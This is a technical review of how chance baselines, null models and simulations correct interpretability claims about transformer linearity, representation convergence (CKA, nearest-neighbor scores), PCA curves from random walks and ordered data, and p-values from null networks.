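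The score for the full stream gradually fell during pretraining in every model tracked, so training did not make it high. Fine-tuning raised the score computed without the skip connection in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.38. This result is more informative because the copied input cannot explain the increase.

In another experiment, they trained small models with a penalty that pulled the activations of successive layers closer together. The layers' own contributions became less linear even as successive activations became more similar.

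### Fitting the feed-forward block alone

Two studies from 2026 leave out the skip connection and fit a linear map to the MLP, or feed-forward block, by itself. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) solved exactly for the best linear map from inputs to outputs for every MLP in three models with 12 layers and a width of 768. Whipp then measured the share of output variance that each map explained on held-out tokens. In GPT-2 this share ranged from 0.996 in the third block to 0.22 in the ninth. Each model's layer-by-layer profile was much the same on Wikipedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles.

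Whipp concludes that this linearity comes from training rather than from the architecture, mainly by comparing GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which have the same width, depth and activation function. In the second block, a linear map explains 95% of the variance in GPT-2 but only 45% in Pythia.

The comparison rules out the activation function as the sole cause. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, also found GPT-2 models easier to linearize than Pythia models and attributed the gap to architecture. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel rather than in sequence, and it encodes token positions differently. The models were also trained on different text, so neither study can separate the effects of training from those of architecture. Training one architecture several times, or measuring the same model before and after training, would be a better test.

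A rough calculation for random weights supports part of Whipp's conclusion. GPT-2 and Pythia both use the activation function GELU, which resembles max(0, z) when its inputs are large. That function splits into two parts:

max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

If z is normally distributed around zero, a linear map captures the first part and none of the variation in the second. The two parts have variances of 0.25 and about 0.09 when z is standard normal, so the linear share is about 73%. The share is higher for smaller inputs, where GELU is closer to a straight line. An MLP with random weights and evenly spread inputs should therefore be at least about 73% linear. The 0.22 in GPT-2's ninth block is far below this baseline, so training probably made that block less linear. The 0.79 in its first block is close to what random weights would give.

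Scores well above the baseline can also mislead, because outputs with large variance dominate them. GPT-2's third block scored 0.996, but a linear map explained only 16% of the variance of its median output coordinate. Nearly all of the score came from a single direction. Pythia's first block scored lower, at 0.92, but its median coordinate reached 0.89, so it is linear across many more of its outputs. Whipp also warns that an unfinished fit can make a nearly linear block look strongly nonlinear. In GPT-2's second block, a linear map trained for 3,000 steps explained only about 25% of the variance, while the exact solution explains 95%.

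Balogh replaced MLPs with linear maps, one at a time, and measured how much each replacement raised perplexity (higher is worse). In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised it by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the least harmful replacement raised it by 1.9%, but replacing the first layer's MLP raised it by 513%.

These tests add the skip connection back, so a small drop in performance could mean either that the MLP is nearly linear or that it adds little to the stream. Balogh notes that in the second case the whole layer will be nearly linear even if the MLP is not. Deleting the MLP would help to distinguish the two cases. A good linear fit does not guarantee a small drop in performance either. In a small LLaMA model, Whipp's linear map explained 96% of the variance in the first block, yet replacing the MLP with it raised perplexity by 76 points.

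Balogh also argues that some of GPT-2 Medium's nonlinear MLPs were harmful, because perplexity fell by 10.2% after Balogh replaced four of them with linear maps and trained the model further. The drop reached 13.5% with continued training, and 17.3% in a version that could mix the linear maps with the original MLPs. But training the original model further, with as much compute as the mixed version used, lowered perplexity by 14.8%. The purely linear version never beat this, so its gains are no evidence that removing the nonlinearity helped.

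### SAE features that cluster together

Some papers that made claims about geometry included random comparisons from the start. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Geometry of Concepts* whether SAE features that are often active in the same passages also have similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and counted how often features were active together in 256-token stretches of 50,000 documents. They divided the features into groups using these counts alone, and one group was active mainly on code and mathematics.

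They then tested in two ways whether the groups matched the geometry. First, they clustered the features again using only the cosines between their decoder vectors, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the labels of the geometric clusters. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its decoder vector. Its results on held-out features were 74 standard deviations better than when they replaced the decoder vectors with random directions.

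Chance cannot explain a match this strong, and the number of features or dimensions does not require it. But the standard deviations do not measure how closely the groups match, because even a weak relationship becomes highly significant with 16,000 features. The classifier was also bound to perform at chance on random directions, because they contain no information about the groups.

Neither comparison identifies the source of the clustering, and Li and colleagues say they have not explained why it forms. Nava and Wyart's work suggests one possible cause, since words that occur together can end up with similar vectors in very simple models. Repeating the analysis with an SAE trained on a randomly initialized Gemma would show how much of the clustering depends on what the model learned.

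The same study also compared the overall cloud of decoder vectors with a Gaussian cloud that has equal variance in every direction. Real activations are far from that shape, so the decoder vectors were almost certain to differ from it too. In a more demanding comparison with the activations themselves, the variance of the decoder vectors fell off more steeply from one direction to the next.

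## Re-analyses of claims that networks converge on the same representation

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. The evidence comes from similarity scores between networks. Some of these scores rise with a network's width and depth even when two networks have nothing in common, so other groups have recomputed the scores with those effects removed.

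### Three ways to compare two networks

To compare two networks, researchers run them on the same n inputs, or on matched inputs such as n photographs and their captions. The activations at one layer of the first network form a table X, and those at one layer of the second form a table Y. Each table has a row for each input and a column for each activation entry. After subtracting the mean of every column, researchers can compute several similarity scores from X and Y.

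Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each network so that the readings along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of directions whose readings are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common score is the mean of the squared correlations, (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p²)/p, where ρᵢ is the correlation for the i-th pair and p is the smaller of the two widths.

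Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the networks arrange the inputs relative to one another. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine between these two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers, which works out as

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M.

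The mutual nearest-neighbor score uses only the order of distances. For each input, researchers list its k nearest neighbors in each network and compute the fraction that appear in both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

### Why canonical correlation fails on wide layers

CCA gives the same score if we multiply X by any invertible matrix A. This seems reasonable, because the next layer could undo A and leave the network's output unchanged. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that no measure with this property can tell representations apart once their width reaches the number of inputs. If X and Y both have rank n, some invertible matrix A satisfies XA = Y. A measure s that ignores A must then give, for any third network Z,

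s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

For CCA, the shared value is 1. A linear probe on a layer this wide can fit any n numbers, including the activations of any unit in the other network. Every direction in the other network therefore has a perfectly correlated partner. Only one of the two networks needs to be this wide.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small image classifiers from different random weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another classifier was at the same depth. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time. Two versions of CCA found it 1.4% and 10.6% of the time, no better than guessing among about ten layers. All the measures passed the test in transformers.

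### Chance similarity grows with width

CKA ignores rotations and uniform rescaling but not other linear maps, so it escapes the exact guarantee. It still has a raised baseline, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) derived in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Suppose the entries of X and Y are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance between a column of X and a column of Y is then zero on average, but in a finite sample its expected square is 1/(n − 1). There are d_x·d_y such pairs of columns, so the expected sum of squares is

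d_x·d_y/(n − 1).

CKA divides this sum by the size of each network's covariance with itself. For two networks of equal width d with normally distributed entries, the result is roughly d/(n − 1 + d). The expected neighbor score is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, because a random list of k inputs contains any given neighbor with that probability.

With n = 1,000 inputs and k = 10, two unrelated networks would score as follows:

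| | Both 768 wide | Both 4,096 wide |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of squared covariances | 590 | 16,794 |
| Expected CKA | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Expected neighbor score | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the CKA baseline. As Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) set out in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the average CKA over all ways of shuffling one network's inputs is exactly

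√(d_eff,X · d_eff,Y)/(n − 1),

where d_eff is the same effective dimension that governs the spread of cosines. With 20 effective dimensions in each network and 1,000 inputs, the baseline is only 0.02, however wide the layers are.

The width effect may also explain part of an older finding. Kornblith and colleagues saw CKA between networks approach 1 as layers became wider, and concluded that wider networks learn more similar representations. Gröger and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA can approach 1 as width grows even when the true similarity stays the same.

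Depth matters because researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often score every pair of layers and report the maximum. With M pairs, chance can raise the expected maximum by up to a constant times σ√(log M), where σ bounds how widely the chance scores vary. The real increase is smaller because neighboring layers have similar scores.

The highest chance score also grows slowly with the number of layer pairs compared. For M independent, normally distributed scores, the maximum is roughly √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.2 for 144 layer pairs and 3.7 for 960. An unbiased version of CKA averages exactly zero under shuffling, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 at n = 1,000, so the best of 960 chance scores would be only about 0.005. Searching for the best pair inflates the result more with ordinary CKA, because each pair of layers has its own baseline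 and taking the maximum favors pairs with high baselines.

### The Platonic hypothesis after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison of 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. To calibrate the scores, they shuffled which caption belonged to which image, recomputed the maximum score over layers after each shuffle, and rescaled the real score so that a value at the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores became zero.

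Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the neighbor score with k = 10 barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance on both measures after calibration.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between very close inputs. After calibration, most pairs of models showed no significant similarity by this measure. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on how near they are. They present it as a refinement, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbors.

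### Whether calibration removed a real trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration can make a genuine trend in CKA disappear. The threshold comes from the maxima of the shuffled scores, which tend to occur at the layers with the most effective dimensions, while the maximum of the unshuffled scores may come from other layers.

Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10. Its calibrated score is (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.22. A larger model has a higher best score, 0.35, but one of its other layers has many effective dimensions and raises the threshold to 0.25. Its calibrated score is (0.35 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.13, so the small model ranks higher after calibration.

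Shi and colleagues found that thresholds followed the largest baseline in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the maximum CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared only middle layers or only last layers, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question, but the evidence for it is thin because the comparison included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. Their explanation is also incomplete. They had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the sign of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend fell to −0.88.

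The two groups' results for unbiased CKA are hard to reconcile. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly affect it, and Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in any family. Gröger and colleagues, however, reported a drop from 0.65 to −0.01. They measured the trend across all language models instead of within families, but that does not obviously explain such a large difference.

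Preprocessing can also change these trends, even the neighbor trend, which survives shuffling. The original study clipped extreme activation values before comparing networks. The BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbor score with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. Clipping may have this effect because it limits the few huge entries that dominate distances in transformers.

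### How local the shared neighborhoods are

Ten neighbors out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, and they may be only loosely similar to the input. A photograph of a car may have other vehicles as its neighbors in both networks because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection to 15 million captioned images. With k fixed at 10, the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of models of the same kind kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in similarly enlarged collections. When k grew in proportion to the collection, so that neighbors were always the nearest 1%, the score between vision and language stayed stable.

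Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to this change of scale. Both results fit the view that vision and language models agree on broad categories but much less on fine distinctions.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models follow the original trend. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, they did not. A line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' similarity scores less accurately than the newer models' own average did. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. The original authors do not seem to have published a reply, although Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing their disagreements.

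Raw scores can also be too low, because different captions can describe the same photograph and language models differ in how consistently they represent those captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) corrects for this noise, which changes both the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with model size.

### Shared structure or shared distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that the contrast between CKA and neighbor scores mixes two differences. CKA is global and depends on the size of distances, while the neighbor score is local and depends only on their order. To separate the two differences, they compared minimum spanning trees. Such a tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length, and the score is the share of links that two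 networks' trees have in common.

This score also rose with model size after calibration, and its rank correlation with the neighbor score across the 204 pairs was 0.968. You et al. concluded that networks converge on global structure too, as long as the comparison ignores exact distances.

The close match was partly guaranteed because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. If that link were missing, we could add it, remove a longer link at the same input and get a shorter tree. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbor links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining shared links were more numerous than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs, but showed no established trend with size. The correlation of 0.968 is therefore much weaker evidence for global convergence than it appears.

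You and colleagues then required the lengths of shared links to agree as well. They gave each link the weight

exp(−|log(length in X / length in Y)|/τ),

after putting both networks' distances on a common scale. At τ = 0.01, the neighbor score kept 5.8% of its original value and the tree score 5.5%. Most of this loss is built into the weight, since a 5% difference in length already reduces a link's weight to less than 0.01. You and colleagues acknowledge that a decline was to be expected, and rely more on another result. As they made the requirement stricter, the trend with model size flattened for both scores, which the formula does not force.

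### Brain scores of untrained networks

Neuroscientists make a similar comparison between language models and brains. A brain score measures how well a regression on a model's activations predicts people's brain responses to text not used to fit the regression. Models trained on computer code get positive scores, which might suggest that they learn some of the abstract structure of language from code.

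Parra (2026) tested this idea in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* by training 25 models with the GPT-2 Small architecture, five on simple English stories and 20 on Python, C, assembly or machine code. Three models with random weights were the baseline. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses in four datasets.

| Dataset | Random weights | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
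| Pereira-243 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Models trained on code had scores close to those of models with random weights, so a positive score is not evidence that a model learned anything about language from code. On Tuckute2024, even the English-trained models scored only 0.051 above the baseline (0.325 versus 0.274).

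Training on English raised scores on the first two datasets, and its advantage over training on code was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Its advantage over random weights was about as large but not significant, because Parra had only three random models. Every English model scored higher than every random one on both datasets, which is the strongest result a rank test can give when comparing five models with three.

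Parra's experiment also shows a limit of calibration by shuffling. On Pereira-243, which has 243 sentences, two models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.67 with each other in the later layers. Their effective dimensions, between about 62 and 83, would give a shuffled baseline of only 0.26 to 0.34. Most of the remaining similarity must come from the sentences, since both models were untrained and read the same text. Gröger and colleagues found no such excess when they passed shared inputs through unrelated random networks, but their inputs were random numbers without the structure of real text. Shuffling the captions in the Platonic comparison likewise corrects for chance similarity but not for any similarity that untrained networks would get from matched images and captions. Running untrained vision and language models on the same pairs would measure that similarity.

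## Simulations: curves that principal component analysis draws from random walks and ordered inputs

Shuffling gives a baseline for data whose true structure is unknown. In a simulation, researchers choose how the data is generated, so they know its structure, and anything else in the output comes from the analysis. Simulations have cast particular doubt on PCA plots because PCA turns random drift and gradual orderings into smooth, regular curves.

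### Every long random walk has the same shape

Researchers can follow how a network learns by saving its weights repeatedly during training, treating each saved set as a point in a space with millions of dimensions, and plotting the points along the first few principal components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what such a plot shows if the weights move at random in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*.

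In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost exactly perpendicular. For steps of length 1, Pythagoras' theorem then puts the positions at times s and t at a squared distance of |t − s|. All such walks therefore have the same shape apart from rotation, and PCA returns the same picture every time. At step t of n, the coordinate along component k is proportional to

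(1/k) cos(πkt/n).

The variance along component k is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, that component's share of the total is

6/(π²k²).

The first component holds 61% of the variance, the second 15%, and the first twelve together 95%, although the walk prefers no direction.

The walk moves steadily from one end of the first component to the other, so it looks goal-directed. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give Lissajous curves, the figures a point traces when it oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

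In the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard*, an interpretability researcher recalls being misled by such a plot. The researcher and a colleague were using a sampler, a program that takes small random steps through the weights near those of a trained network. Every large-scale measurement suggested that the sampler was unbiased, but its first two principal components traced a strange, regular curve. They concluded that the sampler must be drifting in some hidden direction, and only later made the same plot for a pure random walk.

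Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of the image classifier ResNet-50-v2 during 150,000 training steps. In the middle of training, plots of the principal components strongly resembled those of a random walk, and the variances of most components matched too. But the first component had more variance than it would in a random walk, especially near the end of training. They compare this to a random walk with drift, in which every step also includes a small constant push. Unlike the smooth curve, which a random walk without drift also produces, the extra variance in the first component is evidence of directed movement.

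The turning points of a Lissajous curve may still be meaningful. One commenter on the LessWrong post reported that when a network develops in stages, the peak of the second component tends to line up with the midpoint of that development, even if this is far from halfway through the training time. The commenter had only a partial proof and advised treating the idea with caution.

### Does grokking take place in a few dimensions?

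*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026) claims that learning trajectories in grokking stay within two to six dimensions. Xu trained 15 small transformers on three arithmetic tasks at once and applied PCA to the saved weights of each run. The first component explained 90 to 97% of the variance, and the first three explained more than 96%. Xu does not compare these figures with those from a random walk.

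Xu subtracted the starting weights instead of the mean. For a random walk with evenly spaced checkpoints, this raises the first component's share from the 61% above to 8/π², or 81%, and the combined share of the first three to 93%. Random movement would therefore produce most of the reported concentration, and a steady drift could account for the rest.

Xu also rebuilt each final network by adding to its starting weights only the part of the total weight change that lay along the leading components. With two to six components, the rebuilt network kept at least 95% of the original's accuracy on every task. A random walk would reproduce the geometry, since its first five components contain about 96% of the squared length of its total displacement, but it would not reproduce the accuracy, because its endpoint would not solve the arithmetic.

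It is harder to say how surprising the recovered accuracy is. Xu fitted the components to checkpoints from the same run, so they already point toward the finished network. A single direction from the starting weights to the final ones would be enough to reproduce that network exactly, however complicated its algorithm. The number of components needed therefore depends partly on how much the training path bends.

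Closeness to the final weights does not guarantee accuracy either. When Xu instead simplified each matrix's change separately, keeping about 88% of its squared size, accuracy stayed at chance. The networks rebuilt from the leading components may have been closer to the final weights than these simplified networks were. Adding random errors to the final weights, of the same size as the reconstruction error, would show whether the leading components preserve something special or any network that close would work.

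### Circles from smooth similarity

PCA also produces regular curves from items with a natural order, such as weekdays or numbers. Suppose n items lie on a ring, and the covariance between two of them depends only on the number of places d between them. Call it C(d), with C(d) = C(−d). PCA looks for the eigenvectors of the covariance table, which are patterns that the table rescales without changing their shape. If we apply the table to the pattern cos(2πkj/n), where j numbers the items, the result for item i is

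Σ C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/n) = [Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/n)] × cos(2πki/n),

where the sums run over all n values of d. The sine terms for d and −d cancel. The bracket is the same for every item, so the cosine is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The matching sine pattern has the same eigenvalue. With these two patterns as coordinates, the items lie on a circle.

For the seven weekdays, let C be a matrix with entries of 1 for each day with itself, 0.5 for adjacent days and 0 for all other pairs. Its eigenvalues are 1 + cos(2πk/7), which gives 1.62 for k = 1, 0.78 for k = 2 and 0.10 for k = 3, each occurring twice. Centering removes the constant pattern. The first two components then arrange the days in a circle in the order of the week and explain 65% of the variance. The only input was that adjacent days are alike, with Sunday next to Monday.

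The same algebra produces waves from data that contain no oscillations. Konstantin (2012) applied PCA to 1,000 copies of one signal, each shifted by a random amount, and found that the main components were close to sine and cosine waves. Random shifts make the covariance between two moments depend only on the time between them, whatever the signal looks like. Shinn (2023) described such "phantom oscillations" in smooth or shifted signals like those common in neuroscience. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, explain that very different datasets can have similar components. The components alone therefore cannot identify the process that produced the data.

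### Horseshoes from an ordinary line

Items ordered along a line with two ends usually form an arch under principal component analysis. Three evenly spaced items lie on a straight line only if the outer two are twice as far from each other as from the middle one. Measured differences often level off for distant items, so the outer two are less than twice as far apart and the line bends. In a random walk, the start and end are only √2 times as far from each other as from the midpoint, so the three positions form a right angle.

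Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, proved what happens when similarity falls off exponentially with distance. If x is an item's position between 0 and 1, the first two coordinates are approximately proportional to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)).

The first coordinate rises from one end of the line to the other, and the second peaks in the middle. Plotted against each other, they form an arch that statisticians call a horseshoe.

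Their example was the voting record of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed over 669 votes and applied multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that works from a table of distances. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. A model with only a single line of opinion within each party also gave two horseshoes, so the height of each arch need not reflect a second political issue that separates the middle of a party from both of its extremes.

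Diaconis and colleagues could still learn something from the members' order along the arch, though not from the arch's existence. The order broadly agreed with independent ratings of how liberal the members were, but it separated two groups of relatively liberal Republicans who had similar ratings.

### Months, years and stars in language models

Researchers have found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along an open curve with ripples. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace both shapes to word statistics. How often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. Word2vec learns from these frequencies, so by the algebra above, its month vectors have sine and cosine coordinates.

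For years, similarity falls off roughly exponentially, as in the horseshoe model. Karkada and colleagues proved that a wave of frequency k then has amplitude

√(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)),

where σ measures how slowly similarity fades with distance. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes, so the first components give the overall arch and later ones add the ripples. The predicted curves closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a language model.

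A sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can combine the leading components to predict a year or a latitude. Smooth word statistics are therefore another reason not to treat such probes as evidence that the model contains a timeline or map.

Unlike the parabola of a random walk, which appears whatever the data, the circle of months comes from the training text. PCA receives no information about the order of the months, and twelve items can be arranged around a circle in almost 20 million ways, so the calendar order is a real finding about the vectors. A model trained on text without seasonal patterns would not be expected to show it. Once similarity between the vectors follows the calendar smoothly, though, the circular shape adds no further evidence.

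Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

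Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the argument to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They rotated the predicted month positions to best fit the embeddings, which raises the cosine between predicted and actual positions even for a wrong prediction. The cosine averaged 0.96, compared with a chance level of 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

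They also re-examined a report that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. In five of seven models, the leading components came in groups of three, five and seven that matched spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sine and cosine waves on a sphere. The group of three forms the sphere, and the larger groups form ripples on it. Without a large language model, simple word statistics from four astronomy books, totaling only 131,000 tokens, also roughly recovered the objects' positions in the sky, with an average cosine of 0.55.

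Storan and colleagues report a weaker test on ChordBERT, a model trained on musical chord sequences. Predicted and actual chord positions had an average cosine of 0.91, but the predictions relied on similarities between ChordBERT's own activations. The test can therefore show whether those activations are symmetric, but not whether the symmetry came from the music.

### What interventions add to a curve

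Word co-occurrence can't directly explain a quantity that the model has to compute, such as the number of characters so far in a line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. They averaged its activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve.

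A random walk would have about 91% of its variance in six components, so the low dimension is very weak evidence of anything. Ripples appear wherever similarity fades smoothly with distance, so their presence does not show that training optimized them. They may still be an optimal way to keep many values distinguishable in few dimensions, as Gurnee and colleagues argue.

The interventions provide much better evidence. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long and the next word was "aluminum", which would not fit. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the actual character count and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they confined the edit to the six dimensions. They did not search for a direction that gives the desired output, as distributed alignment search does when it trains its patches.

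They also deleted the leading components from the activations and compared the damage with that from deleting a random subspace of the same size. That comparison is weak, because a few random directions out of thousands contain little of the activations' variance. But the deletion did substantial harm only when the next token was a line break, which high variance alone does not explain.

Swapping averages would work just as well if the counts lay along a straight line, so it does not show that the model uses the curve's shape. The relevant evidence is in the attention heads, where Gurnee and colleagues found query and key matrices that rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width. The two curves align when the difference between count and width falls within a certain range, and several heads with different ranges together estimate how many characters remain.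 PCA of the averages does not guarantee that the heads' weights do this.

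## Null models and how to check a finding

A null model is a substitute network or dataset that lacks the claimed structure and goes through the same analysis as the real one. A null that is too weak makes ordinary results look impressive, and one that is too strong can hide real structure. Some findings fail checks that can be done on paper, so it makes sense to start with those before using a null.

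### Checks that need no experiment

The first step in checking a finding is to list the number of samples, the width of the layer, the rank of every matrix involved and the number of layers or directions searched. These numbers give limits such as the k − 1 rule. The settings of the analysis tool belong on the list too. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared language models before and after fine-tuning, using SAEs that keep the 50 largest latents. They left the average number of active latents out of the comparison because that average would be 50 for every model.

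The next step is to list the transformations that leave the measure unchanged. An unpenalized linear probe has the same accuracy after any invertible linear map of the activations, and CKA gives the same score after any rotation. Probe accuracy therefore can't support a claim about the angles between concepts, since an invertible linear map can change those angles. The list also rules out some null models. Randomly rotating the activations is useless as a control for a linear probe, because the probe will always have the same accuracy on the rotated activations as on the originals.

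Then describe a result that would have counted against the claim. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy an equation, such as the one for heat flow, at every point in space and time. They trained SAEs on the hidden activations, removed one latent at a time and mapped where the network's solution changed. At the last hidden layer, the output is a linear function of the activation. Removing a latent with activity z and decoder vector d changes the solution by

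z × (a constant that depends only on d).

The map of the effect is therefore the map of the latent's own activity, and the correlation between the two was 1.000000. The experiment could not have shown the latent acting anywhere else. Patil and colleagues point this out and also intervened at layers 3 and 4, where the change still has to pass through nonlinear layers. The correlation there was 0.76 to 0.91, so those interventions did measure where the effect occurred.

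Finally, when an analysis splits a quantity into parts, researchers can check that the parts add up to the whole. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, estimated how much each attention head and MLP of OLMo-3-7B contributes to a direction associated with refusing requests. The contributions added up to 3.05 times what the model writes along that direction. The calculation had skipped a normalization that this model applies to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Including it brought the ratio to 0.9999. The original check missed the error because it required only that the ratio be at least 0.90.

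### What each null model preserves and destroys

If a claim passes these checks, the next step is to choose a null model that removes the claimed structure but keeps everything else that could produce the same score.

| Null model | Preserves | Destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of examples per label | The link between activations and labels | Could a probe score this well on unrelated labels? |
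| Shuffled sample pairing | The geometry within each network | The match between the two networks' inputs | Is the similarity more than size and width produce? |
| Re-randomized weights | The architecture and the inputs | Everything learned in the randomized layers | Are the architecture and inputs enough? |
| Random rotation | Distances and angles between activations | Alignment with single entries and with other layers' weights | Does the result depend on these particular directions? |
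| Covariance-matched vectors | The mean and the variance in every direction | Clusters, curves and other finer structure | Is there structure beyond the covariance? |
| Random subspaces of equal rank | The number of dimensions | The choice of directions | Is the overlap or effect more than rank alone produces? |
| Repeated training runs | The data and the training recipe | The particular random seed | Is the change larger than the difference between reruns? |

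Control tasks, SAEs with frozen random parts and whole-state patches provide similar baselines for individual tools. Researchers can also randomize a single block of layers or use a checkpoint from early in training. Méloux and colleagues note that several of these nulls take one forward pass or less, so compute is rarely a reason to omit them for a large model. They also ask researchers to name the null they used, since a finding can pass one and fail another.

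Chen and colleagues linked each SAE latent in layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B to the latents in layer 22 that were active at the same time, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. In a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, the top 1% of layer-22 latents received 42.9% of the total link weight, but the share was already 42.7% in the original model, so reinforcement learning had not caused the concentration. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the original model's links, the share fell to about 33.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which showed that the concentration was far above chance. The shuffle test alone could not have shown whether reinforcement learning was the cause.

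### Turning null scores into a p-value

Suppose we run the analysis on the real network and on B null networks. If higher scores favor the claim, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If the real network is no different from the B null networks, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, ignoring ties. The extra 1 counts the real network itself. Without it, a real score above every null score would give p = 0, which no finite number of comparisons can justify. With 99 null networks, two of which score at least as high as the real one, p is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 3/100.

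With B null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). Five null networks can never give a p-value below 1/6, however far the real score is above theirs, while 19 can reach 0.05 and 100 can reach about 0.01. If we test 12 layers and divide the 0.05 threshold by 12 to correct for this, we need p ≤ 1/240 and therefore at least 239 null networks. We need fewer if we compare only the score of the real network's best layer with the score of each null network's best layer. Nineteen null networks are then enough, because the best layer is selected in the same way for every network.

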